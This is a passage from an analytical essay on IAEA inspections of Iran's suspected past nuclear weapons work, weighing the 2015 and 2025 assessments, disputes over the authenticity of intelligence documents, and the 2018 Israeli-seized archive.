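Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples did not support this, because the laboratories found none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage should have left behind. They did find two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but the agency considered that too few to indicate that Iran had used nuclear material there.

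Iran also challenged the satellite evidence for the cylinder with an aerial photograph of its own. The agency responded with more images from different sources, one of them commercial, which supported the presence of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000.

The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation of the building, and that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. It did not conclude that Iran had carried out nuclear weapons experiments in the building. The samples counted against Iran's explanation, but after three and a half years of building work they could not establish what the building had been used for.

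### The final assessment

Amano's final assessment, dated 2 December 2015, went back over all twelve areas.

| Area | Main sources in 2011 | Assessment in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Management of the programme | Member states, partly confirmed by Iran | A suitable organisation existed before the end of 2003; later work was not coordinated |
| Procurement | Member states and the agency's own inquiries | No overall judgement; no information on attempts after 2007 |
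| Nuclear material | Alleged studies and other member-state information | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since declared |
| Bomb components | A document seen in Iran, the smuggling network and member states | No activity directly traceable to the network's designs |
| Detonators | Alleged studies, Iran's statements and publications | Relevant to a bomb, but with growing other uses |
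| Setting off explosives at many points at once | Member states and the foreign expert | Relevant to a bomb, but with a few other uses |
| Hydrodynamic experiments | Member states, satellite images and the foreign expert's publications | Iran's account of the Parchin building not supported |
| Computer modelling | Member states and Iranian publications | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but incompletely |
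| Neutron source to start the chain reaction | Member states | No overall judgement; one indicator weaker than first thought |
| Preparing a nuclear test | Alleged studies and other member-state information | No new information |
| Fitting a warhead to a missile | Alleged studies | Two workshops match the documents; nothing else new |
| Fuzing and firing | Alleged studies | No new information |

The agency assessed that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device in a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. The work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills and capabilities. The agency had "no credible indications" of such activities after 2009, and it had no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work. These findings were more modest than those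 of 2011, when the agency had warned that work might still be going on.

Inspectors' own evidence did most to narrow the case. In 2014 they visited the Gchine uranium mine, which the agency had suspected of supplying a secret programme, and concluded that it could not have produced any substantial amount of material before 2006. The agency also judged that the green salt process in the documents was technically flawed and worse than the one in Iran's declared programme. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms its operator declared. The agency later re-examined the discrepancy and decided that it was within normal measurement uncertainty. This removed a suspicion, but it also meant that inspectors could not use accounting to rule out the few kilograms of uranium metal that member states said were available to the AMAD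 Plan.

Inspectors could also check Iran's own claims without anyone having to expose a source. Iran said that it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it listed five such accidents. The agency found that the dates did not fit and that the accidents had nothing to do with the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which it said had happened at the right time, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

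The inspections supported the documents on some points. Iran let the agency visit two workshops where, according to the alleged studies, engineers had made missile parts, and the workshops' features and capabilities matched the descriptions. The documents therefore referred to real places, though inspectors could not tell from the visits what the workshops had made in 2002 and 2003. Iran also confirmed a significant proportion of the agency's information about who had worked for whom, while denying that the organisations formed a weapons programme. This confirmation was probably the best support the case received, because Iran had the most reason to withhold it.

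The finding on computer modelling relied much more on governments. This was the agency's clearest statement that Iran had worked on a nuclear device, and it covered years after the supposed halt. The agency had seen the models and their results in information provided by member states. It said some of the wording and figures resembled those in research that Iranians had published. Iran denied modelling a nuclear device and refused to discuss its work on high explosives, which it said was for conventional weapons.

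Inspectors' evidence mattered a good deal to the assessment because it limited estimates of how far Iran could have gone and discredited some of Iran's explanations. But the central claim, that Iran had once made an organised effort to learn how to build a bomb, still came mainly from intelligence supplied by member states. The agency had received nothing new in four years on nuclear test preparations or the firing system.

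Heinonen, who had left the agency by then, warned against reading too much into the phrase about 2009. In the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program*, he wrote that Iran might have stopped, but the agency might also have information that had not passed its vetting. Or Iran might have become better at keeping secrets, so less information reached the agency. He complained that Iran had not let the agency interview key people.

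The agency could not take more time to pursue these doubts without delaying the nuclear deal. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, closing the investigation was a condition for carrying out the deal, and the Road-map had set a deadline of 15 December 2015 for the final assessment. The Road-map required Iran to submit explanations and attend meetings on schedule, which Iran did, but it did not require the explanations to be convincing.

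Amano told the Board that his assessment gave "clear answers" about whether Iran had done such work and whether it still was, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015). The Board voted unanimously on 15 December to close the issue. The US State Department found the conclusions consistent with its long-held view. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, disagreed with some of them and maintained that the studies had always been for civilian or conventional military purposes.

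## Were the documents behind the Iran case authentic?

The IAEA found its information on Iran "overall, credible", and Iran called the documents forgeries. Their argument, and the one among outside experts, has run together four questions:

- Is a document physically genuine, meaning an original or an unaltered copy of one?
- Is its content true?
- Did it come from where its supplier says it did?
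- Does it show work on a nuclear weapon?

A document can be authentic in one respect and misleading in another. If an intelligence service retypes a stolen report to protect the thief, the new copy is not physically genuine, but everything in it may be true. Someone can add false notes to a genuine letter. A supplier may invent a story about how a true document got out, to avoid exposing someone. An authentic drawing of a missile nose may have been made for a conventional warhead rather than a nuclear one.

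### Iran's forgery claims

Iran's main reply was its 117-page presentation of May 2008. According to the IAEA's *Mise en œuvre de l'accord de garanties TNP et des dispositions pertinentes* (2008), the French text of that September's report, Iran confirmed some of the agency's information but maintained that the allegations rested on forged documents and invented data. Iran said it could not prove the forgery without copies of the documents, and it worried that some of its answers would reveal secrets about its missiles and conventional weapons.

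Iran could admit some facts and still call the papers forged without contradicting itself, since a competent forger would build a false story around real people and companies. But it then needed to say which parts were false. At meetings in Tehran in August 2008, the agency asked Iran to mark which passages were accurate and which were invented, and offered to work out arrangements to protect its conventional military secrets. The agency also asked to see original letters and contracts, meet people named in the documents, and visit three civilian workshops. By mid-September Iran had met none of these requests, although it could have opened a workshop without having the originals of the disputed papers.

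The agency also pointed out that some measurements in the missile papers appeared again in the papers on detonators and explosives. That suggests the papers came from one project or one careful forger.

Iran sent more written comments in October 2008 and December 2011. In January 2016 it sent a summary of its own assessment, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). One Iranian communication dealt with a paper describing how to set off a hemisphere of high explosive at many points at once. According to IPS's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*, Iran objected that nothing in the paper linked it to Iran, and the agency never answered.

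### Missing seals and a letter with notes

Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, repeatedly told the IAEA that none of the supposedly top-secret papers had security markings and that letters from defence officials lacked government seals. A senior IAEA official conceded the point about the markings but told IPS, in an article republished by Common Dreams, that it was "not a killer argument" because the governments that supplied the papers might have removed the markings. The official did not know whether the originals had any.

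Gareth Porter, an American investigative journalist and the documents' most persistent critic, asked Heinonen about the missing classification stamps in 2010. Heinonen answered that a file copied straight from the computer it was typed on would have no stamps. Porter thought it absurd that an agent could have got to everyone's papers before anyone stamped them, though an agent with access to one shared computer would not have needed the papers. When Porter asked whether the agency had requested the originals, Heinonen replied, "I don't want to answer that question."

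Inspectors had exposed the Niger letters partly by checking their format and signatures, but they could not easily do the same with papers from which a supplier might have removed identifying marks. In late 2009 The Times of London published what looked like a photocopy of an Iranian document about a neutron initiator, the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction. After Porter pointed out that it had no markings, one of the newspaper's columnists explained that parts of the original had been retyped because the original might have alerted Iran to the source of the leak. Readers had to trust the unnamed service that supplied the retyped version.

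In Truthout's *Obama Pins Fate of Nuclear Pact on Documents From an Iranian "Curveball"*, a former IAEA official recalled finding anomalies in the papers' stamps and signature blocks. His account is hard to reconcile with Soltanieh's complaint unless the two men were talking about different papers.

Inspectors could compare one page in the intelligence file with an original. In May 2003 an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan, a small Iranian company, about a control system it had ordered. The copy in the file had handwritten notes mentioning people from the missile project. In January 2008 Iran showed inspectors the original, which had no notes, and by Soltanieh's account they accepted it as genuine. The agency later argued that the letter directly linked the file to Iran.

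Porter objects that only the notes connected the letter to weapons, and anyone could have written them. The senior IAEA official suggested that Iran had whited out the notes, or that the sender had kept a second original with the notes on it. The agency could have asked the engineering firm, but the official gave no sign that it had. The letter does show that whoever assembled the file had obtained a real Iranian business document. A handwriting expert might have settled who wrote the notes, but the United States reportedly would not let Iran copy the letter.

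### Who brought the documents out?

American officials first said that the documents came from a stolen laptop. Later accounts described an Iranian spying for Germany whose wife carried the files to Turkey. In 2010, the German magazine Der Spiegel added that he was a businessman code-named "Dolphin" and that Iran had discovered him in 2003. Porter points out that four of the missile documents cover work finished in January and February 2004, after the spy's reported discovery. He is right that the story cannot be correct as told, although the magazine may simply have had the wrong date for the discovery.

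Porter offers a different account, relying mainly on Karsten Voigt, who coordinated relations with the United States at the German foreign ministry. In November 2004 Colin Powell said publicly that Iran was working on fitting a weapon to a missile. Voigt told Porter that senior German intelligence officials then contacted him in alarm. They said the papers had come from a member of the Mujahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an armed exile group that the United States then listed as terrorist. They considered the man, an occasional source, doubtful and feared a repeat of the Curveball affair.

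Voigt was speaking more than eight years after the event and repeating what others had told him. But the Wall Street Journal had quoted him on 22 November 2004 as saying that "an Iranian dissident group" had supplied the information, so he did not make up that part afterwards. The two stories also overlap more than Porter acknowledges, since in both an Iranian with ties to German intelligence delivers the papers.

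Porter then argues that Israel forged the documents and used the MEK to pass them on. Israel had a motive, and in 2003 its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, set up a unit to brief journalists on Iran's nuclear work, sometimes with documents. Porter also cites reports that Israel had used the MEK's political wing in 2002 to reveal the location of the enrichment plant at Natanz. This example rather weakens his case, because the plant was real. If Israel did send the later documents by the same route, their stated origin would be false, but their content could still be accurate.

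Heinonen told Porter that he had made no effort to find out where the documents came from. "The people providing such documents want to protect their sources," he said. By the time of the 2011 annex, after he had left, the agency had questioned the supplier about its sources, but it did not publish the answers.

### The old nose cone

Porter's best evidence against the content of the papers is that the missile drawings, which date from March and April 2003, show the "dunce cap" nose of the original Shahab 3, which Iran had bought from North Korea (Porter, 2010, *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead*). In August 2004 Iran tested a new missile with a nose shaped more like a baby's bottle. Michael Elleman, who led a study of Iran's missiles, told Porter that engineers must have started redesigning the nose by 2002. The new missile could also reach Israel, which the old one could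 not. It seems odd that Iran would design a nuclear payload for a nose it was already replacing.

Heinonen confirmed that the drawings showed the old nose. He suggested that the designers worked for Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the documents name as head of the weapons project, and not for the missile programme. He said they might instead have received their orders before the missile programme changed its plans. Porter replied that the file included a letter of 3 March 2003 in which Fakhrizadeh asked a missile manufacturer for data. Heinonen then acknowledged that the designers would have needed basic dimensions from the missile programme.

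Porter treats the old nose in the drawings as proof of forgery, which goes too far. Iran declared the Shahab 3 operational in July 2003, and a secret project could have asked for that missile's dimensions without learning about the next one. But outsiders did not know about the new nose until the test, so a forger working before then would almost certainly have drawn the old one, while a real team might have drawn either. The drawings therefore somewhat support Porter's view.

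### The green salt project

The documents named the company Kimia Maadan as the designer of the green salt process. Porter asks why Iran's military would have wanted the company's design when the civilian atomic energy organisation had already tested a Chinese technology for converting uranium and begun building a plant at Isfahan. An American analyst suggested that Iran wanted a fallback "in case we take out Isfahan". Porter mistakenly calls green salt uranium hexafluoride instead of tetrafluoride, but his argument does not depend on this.

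Iranian officials found technical mistakes in the design as soon as they saw it, and Heinonen conceded that it had "technical inconsistencies". Porter attributes the mistakes to a forger, but he also shows that Kimia Maadan's staff had experience only in processing ore, so the company might well have made them itself.

The project's number is harder for the documents' defenders to explain. The documents described a secret programme in which Project 5 covered uranium and Project 5/15 was ore processing. Iran's records showed that the civilian organisation had given the number 5/15 to the ore plant at the Gchine mine on 25 August 1999. An internal IAEA paper dated the start of the warhead programme to early 2002, more than two years later. The agency accepted Iran's records as consistent with what it knew.

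Porter concludes that a forger borrowed a real project number without realising that Iran could prove where it came from. Heinonen told him the agency knew of other contracts involving Kimia Maadan that it had left out of its reports, but he did not dispute the dates. A military programme that took over a civilian project could also have kept the project's number. The match therefore shows that whoever wrote the documents knew something about Iran's uranium projects, but that person could have been an official or a well-informed forger.

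### Kelley on Parchin

Robert Kelley, the former IAEA official, criticised different evidence. In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, Kelley (2016) argued that Iran had probably never built the explosives chamber that member states said it installed at Parchin in 2000. The alleged steel cylinder was about 19 metres long and 4.6 metres across. Kelley estimated that it would weigh 200 tonnes and the reinforced concrete around it another 700. Few countries can make a steel vessel that large, and nobody could make one in a few months. Yet Vyacheslav Danilenko, whom Kelley identifies as the foreign expert in the annex, had said he was still designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000.

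According to Kelley, Iran also could not have removed the chamber unnoticed. Workers would have had to break up the concrete, cut up the steel and truck it all away in view of American satellites. No government reported seeing this.

Kelley wrote this soon after Amano visited the building in September 2015. Two of the agency's findings from that December weaken his argument. Extra satellite images supported the presence of a large cylinder in 2000, and the building's floor had an unusual cross-section. Neither finding proves that the object was an explosives chamber, and the agency did not explain how Iran could have built one so quickly. Danilenko gave his dates about ten years later, though, and may have misremembered them.

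Kelley also doubted the chamber's purpose. He wrote that experiments on setting off explosives at many points do not use uranium, so Iran had no reason to contain them. But the agency thought the chamber was also suitable for hydrodynamic experiments, which can use uranium in place of a real bomb core. Kelley anticipated this point and argued that such experiments are cheaper to do in the open, unless they involve plutonium or take place near a town. That may be true for a country that is not concealing its work, but a government that expects inspectors has a good reason to keep uranium dust indoors.

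He struggled to explain why Iran had spent years altering the site if there was nothing there. He thought Iran was most likely testing how good the agency's intelligence was. Such a test would have done Iran serious harm, because the building work convinced many governments that the country was hiding something.

IPS also reported Kelley's account of a two-page paper that Israel gave the agency in 2009, describing a four-year programme to produce a neutron initiator. Kelley said ElBaradei did not find it credible because it had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. In the same article, Porter found it suspicious that so much of the case led back to Danilenko, because Danilenko had published on both explosives and chambers and a forger could have copied his work. Porter is right that a match with published work is weak evidence of authenticity. But he dated Danilenko's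 lectures in Iran to 2000–2005, whereas Iran later confirmed that Danilenko had been there from 1996 to 2001, so he was in the country when Iran allegedly installed the chamber.

After the final assessment appeared, Kelley complained that it gave no new evidence for some of the agency's most provocative claims, according to LobeLog's *The Case of David Albright's Missing Objectivity*. By contrast, the Institute for Science and International Security, which David Albright heads, called the assessment "evenhanded" but thought that Iran had not cooperated enough for the agency to close the file.

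Albright had been less certain in 2008, when he told Porter that people who had read the documents did not know what to make of them. "Why are there so many pieces missing?" he asked. The pieces may have been missing because a thief could take only some of the papers, or because a forger stopped at three projects.

### Would the papers show weapons work?

Even if the missile papers are authentic, they do not show that Iran was close to having a usable weapon. In 2006 Dafna Linzer reported in The Washington Post on computer simulations of the new payload at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The simulations suggested that the designers were trying to fit a nuclear weapon, but that none of the plans would have worked. Arms Control Wonk (2006) estimated that the Shahab 3's nose was too small for a first Iranian warhead. A real project at an early stage could easily have produced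 designs that failed, which fits the agency's 2015 finding that Iran had not got beyond feasibility studies.

Porter rejects even this. In the Harper's interview *Manufactured Crisis* (2014), he said that the claim of an Iranian weapons programme was based on "false history and falsified records". But some evidence for the programme came from outside the disputed file. Porter himself reports that American intelligence intercepted conversations in 2007 in which a senior Iranian officer complained that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. Porter suggests that the officer meant the end of a debate, or of contingency planning. The published fragments do not rule this out, but a complaint about a halt more naturally implies that work had begun.

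### The graph leaked in 2012

In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that it described as Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. Officials from an unnamed country critical of Iran had leaked it. Its two curves showed the energy released and the power over time for an explosion of about 50 kilotons, more than three times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress soon pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the curves contradicted each other. Power is the rate at which energy is released, so the area under the power curve has to equal the total energy. A 50-kiloton explosion that lasts a fraction of a microsecond peaks at hundreds of millions of kilotons per second. The peak on the graph was many thousands of times higher. The physicists thought that scientists in a national weapons programme were unlikely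 to have made such a mistake, and that the graph was either a hoax or very poor work.

The error does not settle whether the graph was genuine, because real scientists and students also mix up their units. Even a correct graph would have proved little, since anyone with a physics textbook can draw the general shape of the curve for such an explosion. Hibbs concluded that the graph could not support the case against Iran because too little was known about it. After speaking to people likely to know, he came to believe that the IAEA had probably examined the graph before the leak and had debated whether it was genuine. People in Vienna suspected that Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to obstruct negotiations with Iran.

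When those officials leaked the graph, physicists whom the agency had never consulted found the mistake within days. Most of the agency's other documents on Iranian computer modelling never received that kind of public scrutiny.

### Operation Merlin

In January 2015 an American jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking details of a secret operation called Merlin to James Risen, a journalist who had described it in his book *State of War* (2006). Prosecutors put CIA cables about the operation into evidence. In 2000 the CIA had sent a Russian émigré engineer to Vienna, where he left plans at Iran's mission to the IAEA. The plans were for a firing set, the device that sends the electrical pulse to a bomb's detonators. The CIA had built flaws into the plans, hoping Iran would waste years on a design that could not work.

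Merlin shows how a document can pass every physical test and still mislead inspectors. If they had found those plans, which the CIA had created, in an Iranian office, they could have shown that the paper had been there for years, and Iran could not truthfully have denied having it. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that, according to diplomats, the disclosures would probably lead the IAEA to review the intelligence it had received about Iran.

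The operation does not show that anyone forged the alleged studies. The CIA wanted to sabotage Iran's work, and nothing made public at the trial linked its plans to the papers on green salt or the missile. If Iranian engineers had used the plans, they would have been working on a weapon, whoever drew the original. But Merlin makes it harder to dismiss Iran's suspicions as far-fetched, because an intelligence service had manufactured nuclear weapons papers and delivered them to Iranian officials.

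### What the agency revised in 2015

In its final assessment, the IAEA changed or tested some of its earlier claims. The annex had placed a large 2003 explosives experiment "in the region of" Marivan, a town near the Iraqi border. The agency now judged that the experiment had taken place at a location called "Marivan", which it did not identify further. Apparently someone had mistaken the site's name for the town's.

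Kelley had argued that the agency's refusal of Iran's several offers to take inspectors to Marivan was a sign that it did not believe its own information. The correction makes the refusal look less damning, since inspectors would probably have gone to the wrong place and found nothing, and Iran could have presented that as proof that the story was false. But the agency had published the allegation without knowing where the experiment happened, so Iran could not have answered it properly even if it had wanted to.

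The agency also called one sign that Iran had made neutron sources "weaker than previously considered". It did not say which sign or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change vindicates ElBaradei's doubts about the paper from Israel. It still repeated a member state's information that Iran had begun a four-year programme in about 2006. That programme resembles the one in the paper. Iran denied doing any work on such neutron sources.

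The workshop visits gave more support to the documents' authenticity, since both workshops that inspectors entered matched the descriptions in the alleged studies. A third had closed, and inspectors saw it only on video. A forger could have found the workshops' names and addresses in public sources, but would have had more trouble learning what their equipment could do. The match therefore suggests that someone with inside knowledge contributed to the documents, though it does not rule out a forger with help from an agent in Iran.

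### When several reports count as one

The agency relied heavily on the agreement between its sources, which is stronger evidence if the sources were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that an accusation is true start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three governments then each send the inspectors a report that is four times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four, but a report that only repeats another leaves them unchanged.

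| Where the three reports come from | Odds that the accusation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 64 to 4 | About 94% |
| Two independent sources, one of them reported twice | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| One source, reported three times | 4 to 4 | 50% |

If the single source is a forger who would have produced the reports whether or not the accusation was true, the reports are not evidence either way, so the probability stays at 20%.

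Which row applies depends on where each government got its information, and intelligence services keep that secret. If an ally gave a government the information on condition of anonymity, that government may not be free to name its source even to the inspectors. Readers of the 2011 annex knew only that more than ten member states had contributed.

The few published details about particular sources can support either side. In a book quoted in Global Issues' *Report Ties Dubious Iran Nuclear Docs to Israel* (2009), an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer said that the warhead blueprints were identical to designs his agency had obtained "from other sources in Iran". If two people in Iran had separately copied the same blueprint, the match would be strong corroboration. Porter infers from it that both sets came from Israel, in which case it would not be corroboration. Albright told Porter that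 a document received in early 2008 had confirmed Heinonen's trust in the earlier file, and that this document had "probably" come from Israel. Whether Heinonen was right to be reassured depends on who had supplied the earlier file, which he had not tried to find out.

### What the 2018 archive can settle

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The archive bears most directly on whether the AMAD Plan existed, which Iran had denied, and on Kelley's doubts about Parchin. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2*, many of the archive's documents call the suspect building "Taleghan 2", after the explosives chamber inside it. The institute believes Iran later removed the chamber and its X-ray equipment while cleaning up the site. If these documents are genuine, Kelley was wrong to think Iran had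 never built the chamber. But they would not show that the drawings American officials received in 2004 were unaltered, or who had carried those drawings out of Iran.

Israel supplied the archive, and Porter accuses Israel of forging the earlier papers. Anyone who agrees with him will not accept the match between the two collections as evidence that they are authentic, because in his view Israel wrote both. Such a reader can be persuaded only if independent experts can examine original pages, or if inspectors visit places the archive identifies and find something there that Israel could not have planted.

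## What did the nuclear archive seized in 2018 lead to?

On the night of 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran's Shorabad district and took half a ton of files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. The archive and a second Israeli tip helped lead IAEA inspectors to three undeclared sites, and the inspectors found uranium particles at all three. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared sites had breached its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and inspectors have since lost almost all their access.

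### What Israel took and who could read it

Israel seized 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a study from a Washington think tank that is hostile to Iran's government and critical of the IAEA. Israeli officials estimated that this was 20% to 50% of what the warehouse held. They said Iran had gathered the files from around the country after the 2015 nuclear deal and stored them in an ordinary commercial district, without round-the-clock guards, to avoid notice. Israel learned of the plan and watched the files arrive from early 2016.

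Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft in April 2018. American and British intelligence officials judged the files genuine, and scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center published their own assessment a year later. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) points out that the IAEA has the archive too. But outside readers saw only what Israel chose to show them, and could not tell what it had left in the warehouse or withheld.

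According to FDD, the files show that Iran had designed a nuclear weapon by 2003 and planned to build five warheads. They describe a tunnel complex at Parchin that was unknown to the IAEA and probably meant for making uranium bomb parts, and a plan for an underground test site. They also include "deception folders", in which officials recorded the false statements they had made to inspectors so that they could repeat them consistently. The Harvard scholars concluded that the programme was more advanced than outsiders had realised, and that the IAEA's 2015 assessment, which found that Iran had done little more than feasibility studies, "unfortunately, was not correct".

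FDD also says the archive shows that weapons work continued after 2003, contrary to a 2007 American intelligence estimate. It quotes a 2003 memo about splitting the programme into open and secret parts, in which an official insists that the number of staff "will not decrease". The memo is good evidence of what Iran intended in 2003, but not of what the staff were doing in 2005. A note by the physicist Masoud Ali Mohammadi is more incriminating about the purpose of the work. He wrote that neutron research had to stay hidden because "we have no explanation for them", meaning no innocent one.

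In a statement, the IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 conclusions and noted that the Board had closed the matter. It did not mention the archive, and said that it evaluates all relevant information but does not discuss it in public.

### Why Israel could show these documents

Iran learned of the theft when it found its safes cut open, so Israel revealed little by admitting it. Israel did not need to remove names, handwriting or stamps from the papers before showing them.

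The seizure also changed Iran's position. In 2008 it could reasonably complain that it had no copies of the documents it was supposed to refute. Now it knew which files were missing, and if the Israeli officials were right, it still had at least half of the archive. It could have produced neighbouring files to show that Israel had altered a page or added a false one. FDD wanted the IAEA to demand the rest of the archive, but Iran could hardly hand it over while calling the archive a fabrication.

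Israel had not revealed how it learned about the warehouse two years before the raid. But it could show the papers without exposing that source, which the supplier of the alleged studies could not do.

Admitting a theft does not prove that every page is genuine, since a forger could copy the style of real files and hide fakes among half a ton of them. Inspectors still had to look for physical evidence at the places Israel identified.

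### From a speech to a swab at Turquzabad

In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, about five kilometres from the first. He said it held equipment and material for Iran's nuclear weapons programme. He also said that Iran had started emptying it after the raid on the archive, and that the month before his speech Iran had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material and spread it around the city. He urged the IAEA to go there.

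Amano replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that the agency "does not take any information at face value". It would review anything it received, including from third parties, compare it with what it already had and reach its own assessment. He added that the agency sent inspectors to a site "only when needed", and that they had visited every location in Iran they needed to visit.

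Netanyahu's office replied that the agency should immediately send inspectors with a radiation detector, according to Reuters' *IAEA says it will not take intelligence at face value* (2018). A US State Department official supported a visit, but a US intelligence official called Netanyahu's description "somewhat misleading", because nothing in the warehouse would help Iran speed up work that the nuclear deal banned. Israel's defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, said his country would expose more sites at a time of its choosing. This must have made Amano warier of letting Israel set his inspectors' timetable.

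Inspectors visited Turquzabad several times in 2019 and took samples, which contained uranium particles. The IAEA (2025) later described the particles as "anthropogenic" in origin, meaning that people had processed the uranium. So Netanyahu was right that there had been nuclear material at the site, or at least something contaminated with it. The particles could not confirm his figure of 15 kilograms or his claim that Iran had scattered the material around Tehran. They also did not contradict the American official, since old uranium and equipment could have been there without helping Iran to break the deal.

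At least three months passed between the speech and the first visit. Satellite images appear to show that Iran had already begun clearing the site in the summer of 2018. But Albright and colleagues date the clean-up to 2018 and 2019, so a prompt visit might have found containers still there. The agency now believes that Iran had used the site since 2009 to store nuclear material or equipment from its old programme, and it does not know where any of it went. Inspectors needed the containers to learn how much uranium had been present, because particles on a swipe can show what kind it was but not the amount.

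Israel bears some responsibility too. Netanyahu himself said that the January raid prompted Iran to empty the second warehouse. If Israel already knew about that warehouse, it could have told the inspectors privately before Iran cleared it.

The delay did give the agency some political distance from Israel. The United States had pulled out of the nuclear deal that year, and Netanyahu openly wanted the deal to fail. If inspectors had set off for Turquzabad within days of his speech, Iran could have said they were acting for him. Checking older satellite pictures first also gave the agency a chance to find its own reasons for a visit.

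But the agency's finding was independent mainly because its own inspectors took the samples, which they could have done just as well in October 2018. A few weeks of checking was sensible. It is hard to see what the agency gained by waiting months longer that was worth the risk of losing the containers.

### Varamin and "Marivan"

By 2019 the IAEA was also asking about other places, including Varamin and the explosives site it calls "Marivan". It requested complementary access to both, and says it told Iran in detail why. Iran refused at first. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate and let the inspectors in.

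Iran and the agency settled the dispute in a joint statement on 26 August 2020. Iran later described the settlement in a note that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran maintained that the agency's reasons were too weak to create any legal duty, and that it was opening the two sites voluntarily, in good faith. Under this formula, the inspectors got their samples and Iran did not have to accept that a foreign intelligence service could trigger an inspection.

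Inspectors found processed uranium at both places. The Varamin result is the more remarkable because Iran had cleaned up that site some sixteen years earlier, in 2004. But Iran cleared Lavisan-Shian, the fourth place on the agency's list, so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that inspectors could not take useful environmental samples there in June 2004. Iran also would not let them examine the rubble it had carted away.

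At "Marivan", the inspectors could not get into a control bunker next to the explosives range, and Iran later demolished the bunker. Iran had also razed buildings in the support area after the agency first asked for access in 2019. Iran's note gives the bunker's location as Abadeh, in the south of the country, hundreds of kilometres from the town of Marivan. That fits the agency's 2015 correction, which stopped placing the experiments near the town.

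### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of undeclared nuclear material in Iran, "based on all information available". The IAEA responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May 2025, which covers all four sites. Albright and colleagues describe its findings in detail, and Iran replies to them in a note.

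| Site | What the agency concluded | What inspectors found for themselves | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003 Iran used natural uranium to make neutron sources for a bomb and tested them with explosives | No samples, because Iran had cleared the site | The city took the land for an expressway |
| "Marivan" | In 2003 Iran tested four full-size hemispheres of bomb explosives and prepared for a test with a uranium core | Processed uranium particles, 2020 | A disused mine where workers destroyed old munitions; scavengers pulled down the buildings |
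| Varamin | Iran ran a pilot plant for converting uranium from 1999 to 2003 | Processed uranium particles, 2020 | A sodium sulphate plant that closed in 2004 because it did not pay |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored material and equipment from other sites there until 2018 | Processed uranium particles, 2019; containers moving in satellite images | A yard for scrap and general storage, which saboteurs contaminated |

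The agency, which had not previously linked these places, now concluded that the first three, and possibly others, were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. It traced equipment from one to another. When Iran closed Varamin, for example, it sorted the contents into 13 shipping containers by how contaminated they were and marked five as "essential". The agency believes the containers eventually went to Turquzabad. It also reported that a housing for neutron detectors from Lavisan-Shian was identical to one in an explosive test at "Marivan".

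Two of the conclusions revise what the agency had said in 2015. It had attributed a discrepancy in a Tehran laboratory's uranium accounts to measurement uncertainty. It now assessed that experiments there had produced about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, some of which went into the neutron sources. In 2015 it had also said that one indication that Iran made such sources was weaker than it first thought. It now wrote that workers had drilled and processed uranium for them at least twice. The archive probably accounts for much of this change, since the agency had gained little other new information about events in 2003.

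Some of these findings are stronger than others. Inspectors' own samples support the conclusion that somebody handled undeclared uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad, but do not show what the uranium was for. The account of neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian depends much more on documents and photographs, because there was nothing left to sample. At "Marivan" the particles show that uranium was present, but the agency had no information on whether Iran carried out the test with a uranium core.

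The agency also said it had no credible indications that Iran was running an undeclared, structured nuclear programme in 2025. It no longer regarded Lavisan-Shian and "Marivan" as outstanding issues, but said this did not mean they were resolved. Albright and colleagues thought the agency's report was too timid. They wanted the agency to cover about 15 other major sites discussed in the archive and to say that weapons work had continued after 2003 on a smaller scale and with better concealment.

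### Iran's answer

Iran replied on 3 June 2025. It mainly argued that the whole case rested on "fabricated data" from Israel, a sworn enemy that has sabotaged Iranian facilities and assassinated Iranian scientists. Iran said photographs of neutron detectors from such a source were no basis for any conclusion, and that the Board had closed all questions about Iran's past in 2015.

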